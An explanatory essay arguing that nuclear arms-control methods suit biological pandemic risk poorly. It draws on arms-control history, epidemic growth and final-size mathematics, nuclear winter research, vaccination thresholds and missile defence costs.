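# Why nuclear weapons governance is a poor analogy for biological pandemic risk

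## What is being compared, and why was the comparison made?

Nuclear weapons governance is the set of treaties, inspections and military doctrines that states have used since 1945 to try to prevent nuclear war and limit the number of nuclear-armed countries. Biological pandemic risk is the chance that an infectious disease spreads across the world and kills on a large scale, whether it began in nature, in a laboratory accident or in an attack. Governments and scholars have often grouped biological and nuclear weapons together as "weapons of mass destruction", and have sometimes applied rules from the nuclear field to biology. Critics object that the two dangers work too differently for the same rules to suit both.

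### Nuclear weapons and their controls

A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes industrial facilities. When Chyba and Greninger (2004) argued against the nuclear analogy in *Biotechnology and Bioterrorism*, even gas centrifuges, the enrichment technology that most favours a would-be proliferator, were still beyond the reach of non-state groups.

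Much of nuclear governance rests on this bottleneck. Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), most member states renounce nuclear weapons and keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, while five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that the states that renounced weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. Separately, the United States agreed with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, to limit their missiles, bombers and warheads, most of which are large enough to be counted.

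People want to copy nuclear governance because of its record. In 1963 President Kennedy told reporters he feared that as many as 20 countries might have the bomb by 1975. Six had it that year, and Chyba and Greninger put the number in 2004 at eight or nine. They credit the non-proliferation regime with much of that restraint, but object to applying the same model to biological risks.

The other pillar, deterrence, can mean two things. Deterrence by punishment prevents an attack by threatening to harm the attacker in return. Between nuclear powers, it depends on knowing whom to retaliate against and on a second-strike capability, the assured ability to retaliate after absorbing a first nuclear attack. Deterrence by denial prevents an attack by persuading the attacker that it would fail. For example, widespread immunity to a disease makes a city a poor target for that disease without threatening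 anyone. The statement that "deterrence does not work for biology" could therefore be true in one sense and false in the other.

### Pathogens, pandemics and the biological ban

A pathogen is an organism that causes disease, such as a virus or a bacterium. Some pathogens, such as those that cause smallpox and influenza, are contagious, meaning that they pass from person to person. Anthrax can kill people who inhale its spores, but in practice they do not infect others. An attacker using anthrax therefore has to expose every victim directly, whereas a contagious pathogen can spread from the first victims to other people.

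Epidemiologists describe that spread with the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows when R is above 1. If R is 2, one case leads to two, then four, then eight, and the tenth round of infection alone contains 1,024 people. The doubling time is how long the number of infections takes to double. If a share *p* of the population is immune, each case infects only R × (1 − *p*) others on average, and the outbreak shrinks once that product drops below 1. The herd immunity threshold is the immune share at which this happens. In the simplest model it is 1 − 1/R, or three quarters of the population when R is 4. Vaccines are one way to reach it. They are a type of countermeasure, a term for anything that reduces harm once a pathogen exists or has escaped, including drugs, tests, masks and air filtration.

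A pandemic can start in nature, through an accident or through an attack. In *Biotechnology and the Challenge to Arms Control*, a follow-up to the 2004 paper, Chyba divides these sources more finely into natural disease, illicit state programmes, non-state groups, individual "hackers" and laboratory accidents, and asks that every proposed measure be assessed for its effects on all five. Nuclear weapons can go off by accident or by design, but they do not arise in nature. Attribution means establishing whether an outbreak was deliberate, accidental or natural, and who caused it. It therefore has to begin by considering a natural origin, which a nuclear investigator can usually rule out at once.

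Two treaties govern the deliberate part of pandemic risk. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibits the use of bacteriological methods of warfare. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) also bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no verification system. The NPT is a bargain between states that have nuclear weapons and states that do not. Chyba points out that the BWC has no such division, since it forbids biological weapons to every member. The BWC cannot forbid the underlying science, because microbiology is dual-use, meaning it can serve peaceful or hostile ends, and its peaceful uses include most of modern medicine.

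### How the two came to share a category

Nuclear and biological weapons have been grouped together as weapons of mass destruction almost since the atomic bomb was invented. On 15 November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada proposed that countries give up the atomic bomb, along with every other major weapon "adaptable to mass destruction". According to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Martin 2012), Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime science, claimed to have written the phrase and said he meant it to cover biological weapons. The UN General Assembly repeated it in January 1946. Two years later a UN commission responsible for conventional arms needed to distinguish them from weapons of mass destruction, which it defined as atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon "comparable in destructive effect"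 to them.

That definition sorts weapons by how much they destroy, which was a reasonable way to divide work between committees. But a control system has to deal with how a weapon is made, whether anyone can defend against it and whether an inspector could find it, and the definition covers none of these. The grouping has not held up well even as a ranking of destructive power. Chyba notes that few people would now put radiological weapons on the list.

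The objection to the grouping is just as old. George Merck, who had directed the secret American biological warfare programme during the war, warned in his public *Report to the Secretary of War* that many countries, large and small, could develop biological agents without the vast spending or huge plants that the atomic bomb required, and perhaps under the guise of medical research. A New Zealand newspaper printed the warning on 4 January 1946, under the headline *Offensive-Defensive Study Of Disease Germs For Use In War*, almost three weeks before the General Assembly took up the phrase "mass destruction". In Time's *Germs for World War III?*, the bacteriologist Theodor Rosebury also said that any nation with the resources of modern bacteriology could develop such weapons, whether "large or small, rich or poor".

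The reference work *Chemical and Biological Warfare as Weapons of Mass Destruction* quotes the military writer Hanson Baldwin, who argued in 1948 that no scheme of control, however extensive, could give safety from biological agents. He reasoned that peacetime medicine needs these agents and that small, easily hidden laboratories can produce them. Baldwin had no record of inspections for germs or uranium to draw on, but critics of the analogy now use similar reasoning.

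A second comparison was about cost. In 1963 Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist spending the summer at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, toured Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons centre in Maryland, and asked why the United States was making anthrax spores. His guide said anthrax would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was the best possible reason to stop. His reasoning, as he recalled it in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, was that a country that could afford hydrogen bombs had no interest in introducing "a super cheap strategic weapon" that anybody could have. He made this argument in Washington for years, and in 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme. The argument holds whether or not it persuaded Nixon, which Meselson's recollection at 94 cannot establish.

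Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, then speaker of Iran's parliament, drew the opposite lesson from the same premise. In 1988, near the end of a war in which Iraq had repeatedly used poison gas on Iranian troops, he called chemical and biological weapons "poor man's atomic bombs" that were easy to produce, and urged Iran to consider them at least for defence. *Iranian NBC Policy, Capabilities, and Employment Options* records the speech and an estimate that Iraq had used chemical weapons 195 times since 1983. The experience behind the famous phrase was therefore of battlefield gas, not an epidemic. A low price also does not make a weapon a substitute for a nuclear one. Gregory Koblentz, a scholar of biological weapons, observed in Rorotoko's *Living Weapons* that they cannot provide the same deterrent capability, despite the popular nickname.

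The analogy began to shape laboratory rules in the 1990s. In *The "Nuclearization" of Biology Is a Threat to Health and Security*, Franz, Ehrlich and colleagues date the first use of a "nuclear model" in American biology to 1997, when the government began to list dangerous pathogens and register the laboratories that exchanged them. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American media offices and politicians, and five people died. The government then tightened the rules, requiring every laboratory that held a listed pathogen or toxin (a "select agent") to register, keep an inventory and submit its staff to a security check. By 2008 the Justice Department was preparing to charge a senior army scientist with the attacks, and officials were considering another measure used in nuclear and chemical weapons work, the "personnel reliability programme", which can include psychological evaluation,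 polygraph tests and continuous monitoring.

In *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended against a national programme of this kind but wanted the existing security check strengthened. Franz and all his co-authors sat on the board, so their editorial is not independent of its report. Many of the people writing also had a professional interest in lighter regulation, though their factual points about living organisms do not depend on that interest.

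### The objection as Chyba and Greninger put it

Chyba and Greninger made the general case in 2004, arguing that neither Cold War arms control between two powers nor multilateral non-proliferation, the two main nuclear traditions, offers a good model for managing biology. They wrote that civilisation "will have to cope with, rather than shape, its biological future".

They rejected each tradition for a different reason. Non-proliferation works by guarding a hard step, and they expected biology's hard steps to become steadily easier because medicine, agriculture and commerce all fund the advances that make them easier. Superpower arms control restrains two rivals who build offensive weapons against each other. They wrote that in biology, by contrast, "in a sense, we are in an arms race with ourselves." The contest is between attack and defence, open civilian research drives most of it, and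 there is no particular enemy to negotiate with.

They concluded that policy should rely more heavily on disease surveillance and response, which would also help against natural outbreaks. They still supported prevention and wanted to maintain and extend export controls on dangerous pathogens and equipment, and to secure pathogen collections better. They warned against the "silver bullet fallacy", the habit of dismissing a measure because it does not solve the whole problem. Their thesis is therefore narrower than a claim that nothing from nuclear governance transfers to biology. It is also partly a forecast, made more than twenty years ago, of where biotechnology was heading.

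Four claims carry the argument, and each can be tested separately.

One difference is that a contagious pathogen keeps producing new cases after its release, while a warhead does its damage once. The size of a stockpile is therefore probably a poor measure of pandemic risk, but arms control treaties are largely agreements about stockpile size.

Another difference is that countermeasures to disease exist. Chyba and Greninger's example was SARS, a new respiratory disease that spread internationally in 2003. It killed more than 800 people before health authorities stopped it, without a vaccine or cure, by tracing and quarantining contacts. They did not generalise from this success, because influenza spreads too easily for the same methods to work, and they worried that a competent attacker could work around any given defence. Although they criticised the nuclear analogy, they took their name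 for overlooking this risk, the "fallacy of the last move", from a 1970 book on the nuclear arms race by the weapons physicist Herbert York.

The most contested claim is that more actors are capable. If small groups can do what once took a state, treaties among states will miss them. Yet the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, tried to attack Tokyo with anthrax in 1993 and harmed nobody. Chyba also stresses how few groups have tried at all. It is unclear whether the other groups lacked the means or the wish, and this matters a good deal for policy.

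The last claim is that biological materials cannot be counted. Nuclear material exists in discrete quantities, but a laboratory can grow a large amount of most select agents from a tiny sample, and most of them also occur in nature. NSABB gave these as its main reasons for thinking select agents unsuited to nuclear-style controls. However, smallpox officially survives in only two repositories, and Chyba thinks inspections could still be useful against large state production plants.

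One of these claims can hold for a particular threat when another does not. Anthrax is as hard to inventory as smallpox would be, because it too can be grown from a small sample, but it does not spread from person to person. A natural pandemic does spread this way and calls for countermeasures, even though no hostile actor is involved. An argument that treats "biological weapons" as a single category will tend to blur such cases, as the term "weapons of mass destruction" does.

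### Which risk is larger, and which policies suit each

The dispute over the analogy is about whether nuclear methods of control would work for biology, which is a separate question from whether pandemics or nuclear weapons are more dangerous. Chyba and Greninger held that chemical and biological weapons would "often pose far lesser threats than nuclear weapons". They wrote this a year after the United States had gone to war over Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, and they thought no case for war should use that phrase without saying which weapons it meant. They still regarded biology as the field where nuclear methods would fail. A reader could consistently hold the reverse, that an engineered pandemic is the worse prospect and that strict control of materials is the right answer to it.

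The mistake is usually to reason that because biological threats are as grave as nuclear weapons, they should be governed in the same way. In 2006 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, called for an approach to biotechnology as ambitious as the one the world devised for nuclear power at the start of the nuclear age. If this is a claim about how much effort is needed, it is compatible with everything the critics say. It supports safeguards and inspectors only if we also assume that pathogens behave like uranium.

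Size also matters to policy because a measure against terrorism could increase deaths from disease. Chyba compared the five deaths from the anthrax letters with the roughly 14 million people then dying of infectious diseases each year, mostly in poor countries. A control that slowed medical research would have to prevent a great deal of terrorism to make up for even a small increase in infectious disease deaths. In 2005, an African meeting made a political version of this argument in a declaration called the Kampala Compact, which accepted that biological weapons could be catastrophic for Africa but called it "illegitimate" to address them without also addressing infectious disease.

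## What does self-replication change about the harm?

A nuclear explosion and an epidemic both start with exponential growth. In a bomb, a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium or plutonium, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split more nuclei. If each split caused two more, about eighty rounds would use up a kilogram of uranium in roughly a microsecond. The growth ends when the bomb blows itself apart. All of it happens inside the weapon, using fuel that the builder put there.

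A contagious pathogen keeps multiplying after its release by infecting people who are not immune. Infections grow for as long as the reproduction number, R, stays above 1. This growth takes weeks or months, which is slow enough for people to intervene. The eventual harm therefore depends much less on the size of the original release than the harm from a nuclear attack depends on the size of the attack.

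### Why nuclear damage adds up

The energy of an explosion spreads through a volume, so the distance at which the blast can knock down a building grows only with the cube root of the bomb's yield. The area destroyed grows with the square of that distance, or roughly as yield to the power 2/3. A one-megaton bomb releases 67 times as much energy as a 15-kiloton bomb, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, but its blast flattens only about 16 times the area. Eight 125-kiloton bombs release the same total energy as the one-megaton bomb and flatten twice as much ground. In clear air, the heat weakens with the square of the distance, so the area exposed to burns grows faster than the area flattened, almost in proportion to yield, although haze, hills and buildings block some of the heat.

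The immediate harm from a nuclear war is roughly the sum of the harm from each weapon used. Twice as many bombs on similar cities kill about twice as many people, so it makes sense for a treaty to limit the number of weapons. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about 9,615 deployable warheads in June 2025. A war would probably not use all of them. Some earlier studies assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, but the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) considers about half more likely.

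### From one case to a million

While almost everyone can still catch a new disease, the number of infections grows as

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

where N₀ is the number at the start, t is the time since then and T is the doubling time. The time needed to reach a given number N is therefore T × log₂(N/N₀).

If infections double every three days, one infection becomes a million in about 60 days, or twenty doublings. Starting with 100 infections skips the first 6.6 doublings and brings that date forward by only about 20 days, even though a factor of a hundred is roughly the gap between the smallest nuclear arsenals and the largest.

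The speed of spread depends both on R, the number of people each case infects, and on how long those infections take. With an R of 3 and a three-day doubling time, a typical case passes the infection on after just under five days. If that interval were twenty days, infections would double only about every 13 days, and the first million would take more than eight months.

### How far an unchecked epidemic goes

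Growth slows as infectious people increasingly meet others who have already had the disease. Suppose that a share z of a large population catches it in the end, that nobody was immune at the start and that nobody does anything to stop it. Each infected person has R contacts close enough to pass the disease on, so the average member of the population has R × z such contacts with infected people. If these contacts fall at random, the chance of having none at all is exp(−R × z), where exp stands for the number e raised to the power in brackets. The share of people who escape is also 1 − z, by definition. Setting the two equal gives the final-size equation:

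z = 1 − exp(−R × z)

*Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases* (2025) explains the equation as a requirement that the probabilities be consistent with each other. When R is 3, the solution is 0.94, which means that about 94% of the population catches the disease.

The initial number of cases does not appear in the equation because it barely affects the final share of people infected. In a world of eight billion people, starting with a million cases instead of one raises that share by about a thousandth of a percentage point.

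The 94% is also above the herd immunity threshold, which is two thirds when R is 3. At the threshold, the epidemic stops growing but doesn't end, because people who are already infectious go on infecting others. In the simplest model, 30% of the population is infectious at the peak, according to a formula in *Daily Profile of COVID-19 Infections in Germany, throughout the Pandemic* (2025). Another 27% of the population catches the disease after the peak, which brings the total to 94%.

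Some complications, such as a delay of a few days before infected people become infectious, don't change the final size. Others reduce it. People differ in how easily they catch a disease, and those who catch it most easily tend to do so early, so those left are harder to infect. *Dependence Structure and Epidemic Outcomes in Heterogeneous SIR Models* (2026) includes a version of the equation that accounts for this. If susceptibility follows an exponential distribution, in which many people are hard to infect and a few are very easy to infect, an R of 3 means that two thirds of the population is eventually infected.

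People also change their behaviour when their neighbours fall ill, which lowers R, so the 94% is better read as what happens if nobody reacts than as a forecast. R can also rise during an epidemic, because a pathogen mutates as it multiplies and the response affects which mutants spread. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* simulates this effect for COVID-19.

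### Most single introductions die out

These calculations assume that the outbreak grows. When only a few people are infected, they may all happen to recover without infecting anyone else, even if R is well above 1.

Miller (2018), in *A primer on the use of probability generating functions*, shows how to calculate the chance. Let q be the probability that a chain of infections starting with one person eventually dies out. This happens only if the chain started by each person they infect also dies out. If p₀ is the chance that someone infects nobody, p₁ the chance that they infect one person, and so on, then

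q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + p₃q³ + …

and the answer is the smallest q between 0 and 1 that satisfies the equation. If everyone is equally infectious and transmission is random, the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution, and the equation shortens to q = exp(−R × (1 − q)). For an R of 3, q is 0.06. This is the final-size equation again, with q in place of 1 − z, so the chance that one case comes to nothing equals the share of people who escape a full epidemic.

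Real diseases often spread much less evenly. Most people with COVID-19 infected nobody and a few infected dozens, which epidemiologists call superspreading. They measure the unevenness with a dispersion parameter, k, and a smaller k means that fewer people do most of the spreading. The equation becomes

q = (1 + R × (1 − q)/k)^(−k)

If R is still 3 but the dispersion parameter k is 0.1, the probability q that an outbreak starting from one case dies out rises to 0.84. Each case still infects three people on average, but 71% of cases now infect nobody, compared with 5% under the Poisson assumption.

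The figure of 0.1 comes from the first months of COVID-19, when some countries had imported cases but little local spread. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* fitted a model to the imported and local cases in each affected country and estimated k at about 0.1, with a range of 0.05 to 0.2 if R was 2.5. On that estimate, about 10% of infectious people caused 80% of the spread.

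Later data suggest less extreme superspreading. The meta-analysis *Superspreading of SARS-CoV-2* pooled 9,591 initial cases from 259 studies and put k at 0.27, which would lower the chance of dying out to 65% for an R of 3. In the pooled data 67% of cases infected nobody, but the average case infected only 0.88 others, so the virus was not spreading freely. For the original SARS virus, *Lockdowns exert selection pressure* cites a k of 0.16, which gives 76% at the same R. At all three values of k, an outbreak that starts from a single case is more likely than not to die out.

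The table applies these equations to four values of R.

| R | Final share infected, with no response | Share infectious at the peak | Chance that one case dies out, even spread | Chance that one case dies out, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 6% | 42% | 93% |
| 2 | 80% | 15% | 20% | 89% |
| 3 | 94% | 30% | 6% | 84% |
| 5 | 99% | 48% | 0.7% | 78% |

The starting number of infections does matter at this early stage. If ten infected travellers arrive separately in a country, and k is 0.1, the chance that all ten chains of transmission die out is only 17%. Beyond a few dozen introductions, an epidemic is close to certain, and more introductions only make it start sooner.

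Averages are misleading for the same reason. *Sensitivity Analysis and Optimization of Stochastic Epidemic Models under Parameter Uncertainty* (2026) approximates the expected number of infections as (1 − q) × N × z, where N is the population. In a city of a million people, with an R of 3 and a k of 0.1, that comes to about 152,000. Hardly any outbreak would be near that size, because five times in six the disease would die out after a few cases, and otherwise, if nobody responded, it would infect about 940,000 people.

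### Biological agents that behave more like bombs

None of this applies to anthrax, because it does not pass between people. As with bombs, two attacks do about twice the harm of one, and the amount of material matters.

A non-contagious biological weapon would be unreliable. Furmanski (2015) drew on the American biological weapons programme of 1942 to 1969 to argue in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against a proposal to replace nuclear deterrents with such weapons. Weather and surroundings could each change their effect by several orders of magnitude, whereas a nuclear weapon works in any weather against almost any target.

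Anthrax also differs from a bomb in that doctors can treat people after exposure. During the 2001 letter attacks, staff at a Senate office building received antibiotics at once and none of them fell ill. At two postal centres nobody recognised the exposure in time, and seven workers developed inhalation anthrax. Two of the seven died, well below the 90% death rate that earlier assumptions implied. Once all the exposed workers were taking antibiotics, no new cases appeared among them.

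People died because of the delay at the postal centres, but the number of people at risk stayed the same throughout. With a contagious disease, a delay also endangers people who had not been exposed when it began.

### Nuclear winter as a counterexample

A nuclear war could also kill people who live nowhere near a target. Burning cities produce soot. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years, blocking sunlight and cooling the ground. Scientists in the early 1980s called this cooling "nuclear winter". With enough soot, harvests would fail around the world, including in countries that took no part in the war.

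The possible death toll of a nuclear war is enormous and very uncertain. Estimates "range from none to Earth's population", according to the abstract of an October 2026 Stanford lecture by Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who has worked on the question for decades (CISAC, *The Science of Nuclear Winter*, 2026). Toon puts deaths from explosions in populated areas in the hundreds of millions. Environmental changes and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many, mostly through the collapse of agriculture.

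Much of the recent dispute is about a smaller war, in which India and Pakistan each detonate fifty 15-kiloton weapons. Toon, Alan Robock and others had estimated that the fires would put about five million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere and cool the planet. A group at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, then simulated the fires. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018) found that they would make about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, close to the earlier estimate, but that the vast majority would never reach the upper atmosphere. The simulations showed much less cooling, limited to about five years, and no nuclear winter. When the group instead started their climate model with five million tonnes of soot already at high altitude, they got roughly the same cooling as the earlier studies. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about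 how much soot would get that high, since they agree fairly well about what it would do to the climate once there.

Robock and colleagues objected that the Los Alamos group's simulated fires had too little fuel and too much wind, that the simulation was too short, and that it left out the heat released as clouds form, which helps smoke rise. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos group ran more cases with different amounts of fuel and defended their wind speeds, but accepted that modeling the heat from clouds needed more work.

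*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) used different models for the same hundred weapons and found that the result depended heavily on fuel. When the fires burned 10 kilograms of material per square metre, the soot soon washed out and the global climate did not change. At 160 kilograms, with fires that behaved like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and the surface cooled for about four years, compared with eight to fifteen in earlier studies. The same set of models can therefore support either side, depending on what a modern city contains and how it burns. Toon's abstract describes measurements of smoke from burning buildings as "now non-existent".

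Congress asked the National Academies to review the evidence on nuclear winter, and their 2025 study neither confirmed nor ruled it out. The committee proposed four scenarios for future research, involving 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one, but did no modelling of its own and did not estimate the effects of any of them. Its remit excluded radioactive fallout. The committee concluded that uncertainty builds up at every step from the choice of targets through fire, smoke and climate to food and society, and it recommended that modelling groups run the same cases and compare results.

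Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, explains the split partly by employer. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally found severe effects, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have generally doubted them. Ross argues that the laboratories have an interest in the answer, since a first strike makes little sense if its smoke would ruin the attacker's own harvests. That interest is a good reason for outsiders to check the laboratories' work, but it is not evidence about how high soot rises. New studies continue to find large effects. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes research with a British climate model that found years of severe disruption from even a small conflict. The United Nations has appointed a panel of 21 scientists to report in 2027, in its first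 study of the subject since 1988.

Soot would also damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Xu and colleagues estimated from existing simulations that a war between India and Pakistan would cause up to 75,000 extra deaths from skin cancer over a century. A far larger war between the United States and Russia would lead to as many as 17,000 fewer skin cancer deaths, because its smoke would shade the ground. The calculation uses the population of 2000 and doesn't account for the people whom the war or famine would kill, so it isolates one effect and is not a realistic forecast. It also assumes that five million tonnes of soot would rise high into the atmosphere, which Los Alamos disputes. Even 75,000 deaths over a century is modest, given that skin cancer already kills more than 20,000 people a year in the United States alone.

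If the more severe estimates of nuclear winter are right, a nuclear war in one region could endanger the whole world, as a contagious agent can. The harm would continue after the explosions as famine developed over months and years, and the number of deaths would depend partly on how governments shared out food. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* adds that even a limited exchange could make food prices soar and water and power systems fail far from the blasts, because modern economies are tightly linked.

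The soot that causes nuclear winter does not reproduce. Its quantity depends on how many cities burn and how much fuel they hold, and after that it only declines. The harm need not rise in proportion to the number of weapons, since the loss of sunlight levels off once the smoke is thick enough, and the skin cancer figures even fall as the number of weapons rises. Still, a treaty that removed most of the world's warheads would make the worst possible nuclear winter less severe. The risk of nuclear winter would therefore be a reason to value arms reductions more highly, but it does not support using the same method on pathogens.

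### Stockpiles, timing and distance

A treaty limit on quantity would achieve very little for a contagious agent. In the example with an R of 3, cutting initial infections from 100 to one delays the millionth infection by 20 days. Halving transmission to an R of 1.5 delays it by about 100 days if the outbreak starts from one case, and reduces the final share infected from 94% to 58%. A ban can still be worth having, because no release at all is very different from a small one. But shrinking a stockpile of a contagious agent would not improve safety nearly as much as cutting a nuclear arsenal from 10,000 warheads to 1,000.

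The timing of a response matters far more in an outbreak than after a nuclear explosion. If infections double every three days, a two-week delay means 25 times as many infections, and preventing one infection today prevents about a thousand a month from now if growth continues. A small outbreak can also die out by chance. If everyone spreads the disease equally, halving transmission before the first case arrives raises the chance of this from 6% to 42%. Once a thousand people are infected, the chance that the outbreak dies out is effectively zero unless each case infects, on average, no more than one other person.

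Distance offers little protection either. Chyba and Greninger pointed out that the most dangerous contagious diseases have incubation periods longer than an international flight, so an infected traveller can get home before feeling ill. A single nuclear detonation would be a catastrophe for one city, and the regional wars in the climate dispute involve a hundred detonations. One infected person can be enough to start a pandemic, though the odds are usually against it. This is true whether that person caught the disease from an animal, a laboratory or an attack, and whichever country it happened in. The surveillance that Chyba and Greninger recommended therefore has to work abroad as well as at home.

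## Is there anything like a vaccine against a nuclear weapon?

A vaccine prepares the immune system for a pathogen, so a person has some protection before being exposed. It also helps protect other people, because someone who doesn't catch a disease can't pass it on. Vaccination has eradicated one human disease, smallpox. Missile interceptors, shelters and iodine tablets each provide some protection against nuclear weapons, but none of them can end the threat, and missile defence may lead an opponent to build more weapons.

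### How many people need the vaccine

Suppose that a share c of the population receives a vaccine, which makes a share E of them immune and does nothing for the rest. An outbreak shrinks if the immune share of the population, now c × E, is above the herd immunity threshold of 1 − 1/R, which requires

c > (1 − 1/R) / E

Dividing by E accounts for people the vaccine fails to protect. *Determining Herd Immunity Thresholds for Hepatitis A Virus Transmission* applies the same formula to vaccination among people who inject drugs. The formula holds if people mix at random and E measures protection against catching and spreading the disease. A vaccine that prevents only severe illness saves lives but does not lower R.

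With an R of 3 and a vaccine that is 90% effective, the required coverage is 0.667 / 0.9, or about 74%. That leaves a third of the population without immunity, the 26% who were not vaccinated and the 7% in whom the vaccine did not work. They are still safe from a large epidemic because too few people around them can carry the infection.

Vaccination also helps when coverage is below the threshold. If only half the population has this vaccine, R falls from 3 to 1.65, and an otherwise uncontrolled epidemic infects 37% of people instead of 94%. Direct protection alone would lower the figure only to 52%. The rest of the reduction comes from vaccinated people blocking chains of infection before they reach others, which *Quantifying indirect and direct vaccination effects arising in the SIR model* describes as shielding.

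Some diseases spread too easily for a given vaccine to stop them alone. If R is 6 and the vaccine is 80% effective, the formula gives a required coverage of 104%, which is impossible. Vaccinating everybody would still leave R at 1.2. The epidemic would grow slowly and infect about 6% of the population, rather than nearly all of it, and other measures could stop it by cutting the remaining transmission by more than a sixth. A more effective vaccine could stop the epidemic without those measures. *Are the Objectives Proposed by the WHO for Routine Measles Vaccination Coverage* calculates that a 95% effective vaccine needs 87.7% coverage against measles with an R of 6, and more than 99% if R is 19.

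### How vaccination ended smallpox

The smallpox vaccine was the first successful vaccine. Edward Jenner developed it in 1796, after observing that milkmaids who had caught cowpox, a related disease, did not catch smallpox. The World Health Organization began an intensified campaign to eradicate smallpox in 1967 and declared success in 1980.

The campaign first aimed to vaccinate more than 80% of people in the countries where smallpox was still common. Local teams then searched for the remaining cases and vaccinated the people around each one, a method developed by the American epidemiologist William Foege. The history magazine Origins calls this a "ring" of vaccination around the virus. Ring vaccination can work with far fewer doses than the coverage formula suggests, because real infections spread through particular contacts. If health workers find those contacts in time, they need to vaccinate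 only the people the virus is likely to reach next.

Smallpox suited this method unusually well. Its rash was easy to recognise, people seldom spread it before they felt ill, and the vaccine could still protect someone for a few days after exposure. The virus also had no animal host from which it could return. The last person to catch it naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia in October 1977, although a laboratory accident in England caused two more cases the following year.

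International donors spent $98 million on the campaign against smallpox and the affected countries spent $200 million, according to the Center for Global Development. It estimates that the United States saves its entire contribution every 26 days because it no longer has to vaccinate against the disease or treat it. The end of routine vaccination also means that most people alive today have no immunity to smallpox, so a virus released from a laboratory or a weapons programme would spread more easily than in 1970.

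### Vaccinating before an attack

Koblentz (2004) pointed out in *Pathogens as Weapons* that biological weapons are the only weapons against which soldiers and civilians can be vaccinated before an attack. For vaccination to work, he wrote, the defender must know which population is at risk and which agent the attacker will use, have a suitable vaccine, and have time to give it.

These conditions are hard to meet when an attacker can choose among agents. Koblentz counted some thirty pathogens discussed in the open literature as possible weapons. He found licensed vaccines against only two of the most dangerous, anthrax and smallpox, and thought immunising people against the full range was neither feasible nor desirable. A missile interceptor has an advantage here because it doesn't need to match a particular warhead.

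Even when the agent is known and a vaccine works, people have to accept it. In December 2002, before invading Iraq, the United States began a programme to vaccinate nearly a million soldiers, health officials and medical workers against smallpox. The armed forces vaccinated more than 500,000 people. By late 2003, fewer than 40,000 civilians had taken part, against a goal of 440,000.

A government can also store a vaccine and use it when warned of an attack or after the first cases. Furmanski cites the American swine flu programme of 1976, which immunised 40 million people in three months. He calls the programme "ill-fated", and the expected pandemic never came, but it suggests how quickly a country can vaccinate people once it has a vaccine. How quickly scientists can develop a vaccine for a new disease is a separate problem.

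### Missile defence

A missile defence system tries to destroy a missile or its warhead on the way to the target. Furmanski regards this as the only real defence against nuclear attack, but thinks it may be unattainable because a single failure could be unacceptable. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to protect it from intercontinental missiles. Even a moderate-sized attack would overwhelm them, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*.

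In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger shield, now called Golden Dome. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system broadly matching the order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts the cost at $185 billion and says that outside estimates are for a different system from the one he is building. The Pentagon has refused to brief CBO on the design, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), so the two figures are hard to compare.

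Interceptors in orbit account for about 60% of CBO's total. They would have to reach a missile within three to five minutes of launch, while its engines are still burning. Satellites in low orbit can't hover over a launch site, so most are out of range at any given moment. CBO calculated that keeping 20 within reach at all times, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles, would take 7,800 satellites. Each lasts about five years, which means launching roughly 30,000 over two decades. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* gives the price of this layer as $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each missile it could engage at once.

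Engaging a missile does not guarantee stopping it, as CBO says in a passage quoted in Breaking Defense's *Golden Dome-style missile shield could cost up to $1.2T over 20 years*. If each shot had an 80% chance of hitting, independently of the others, two shots would stop a given missile 96% of the time. Against ten missiles, with two shots at each, the defence would stop all ten only about two times in three.

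Missile defence has no equivalent of herd immunity. An epidemic with an R of 3 dies out when two thirds of the population is immune, because each infection depends on an earlier one. Warheads do their damage independently, so if a shield stopped 90% of a thousand warheads, the other hundred would do as much damage as a hundred fired at a country with no shield.

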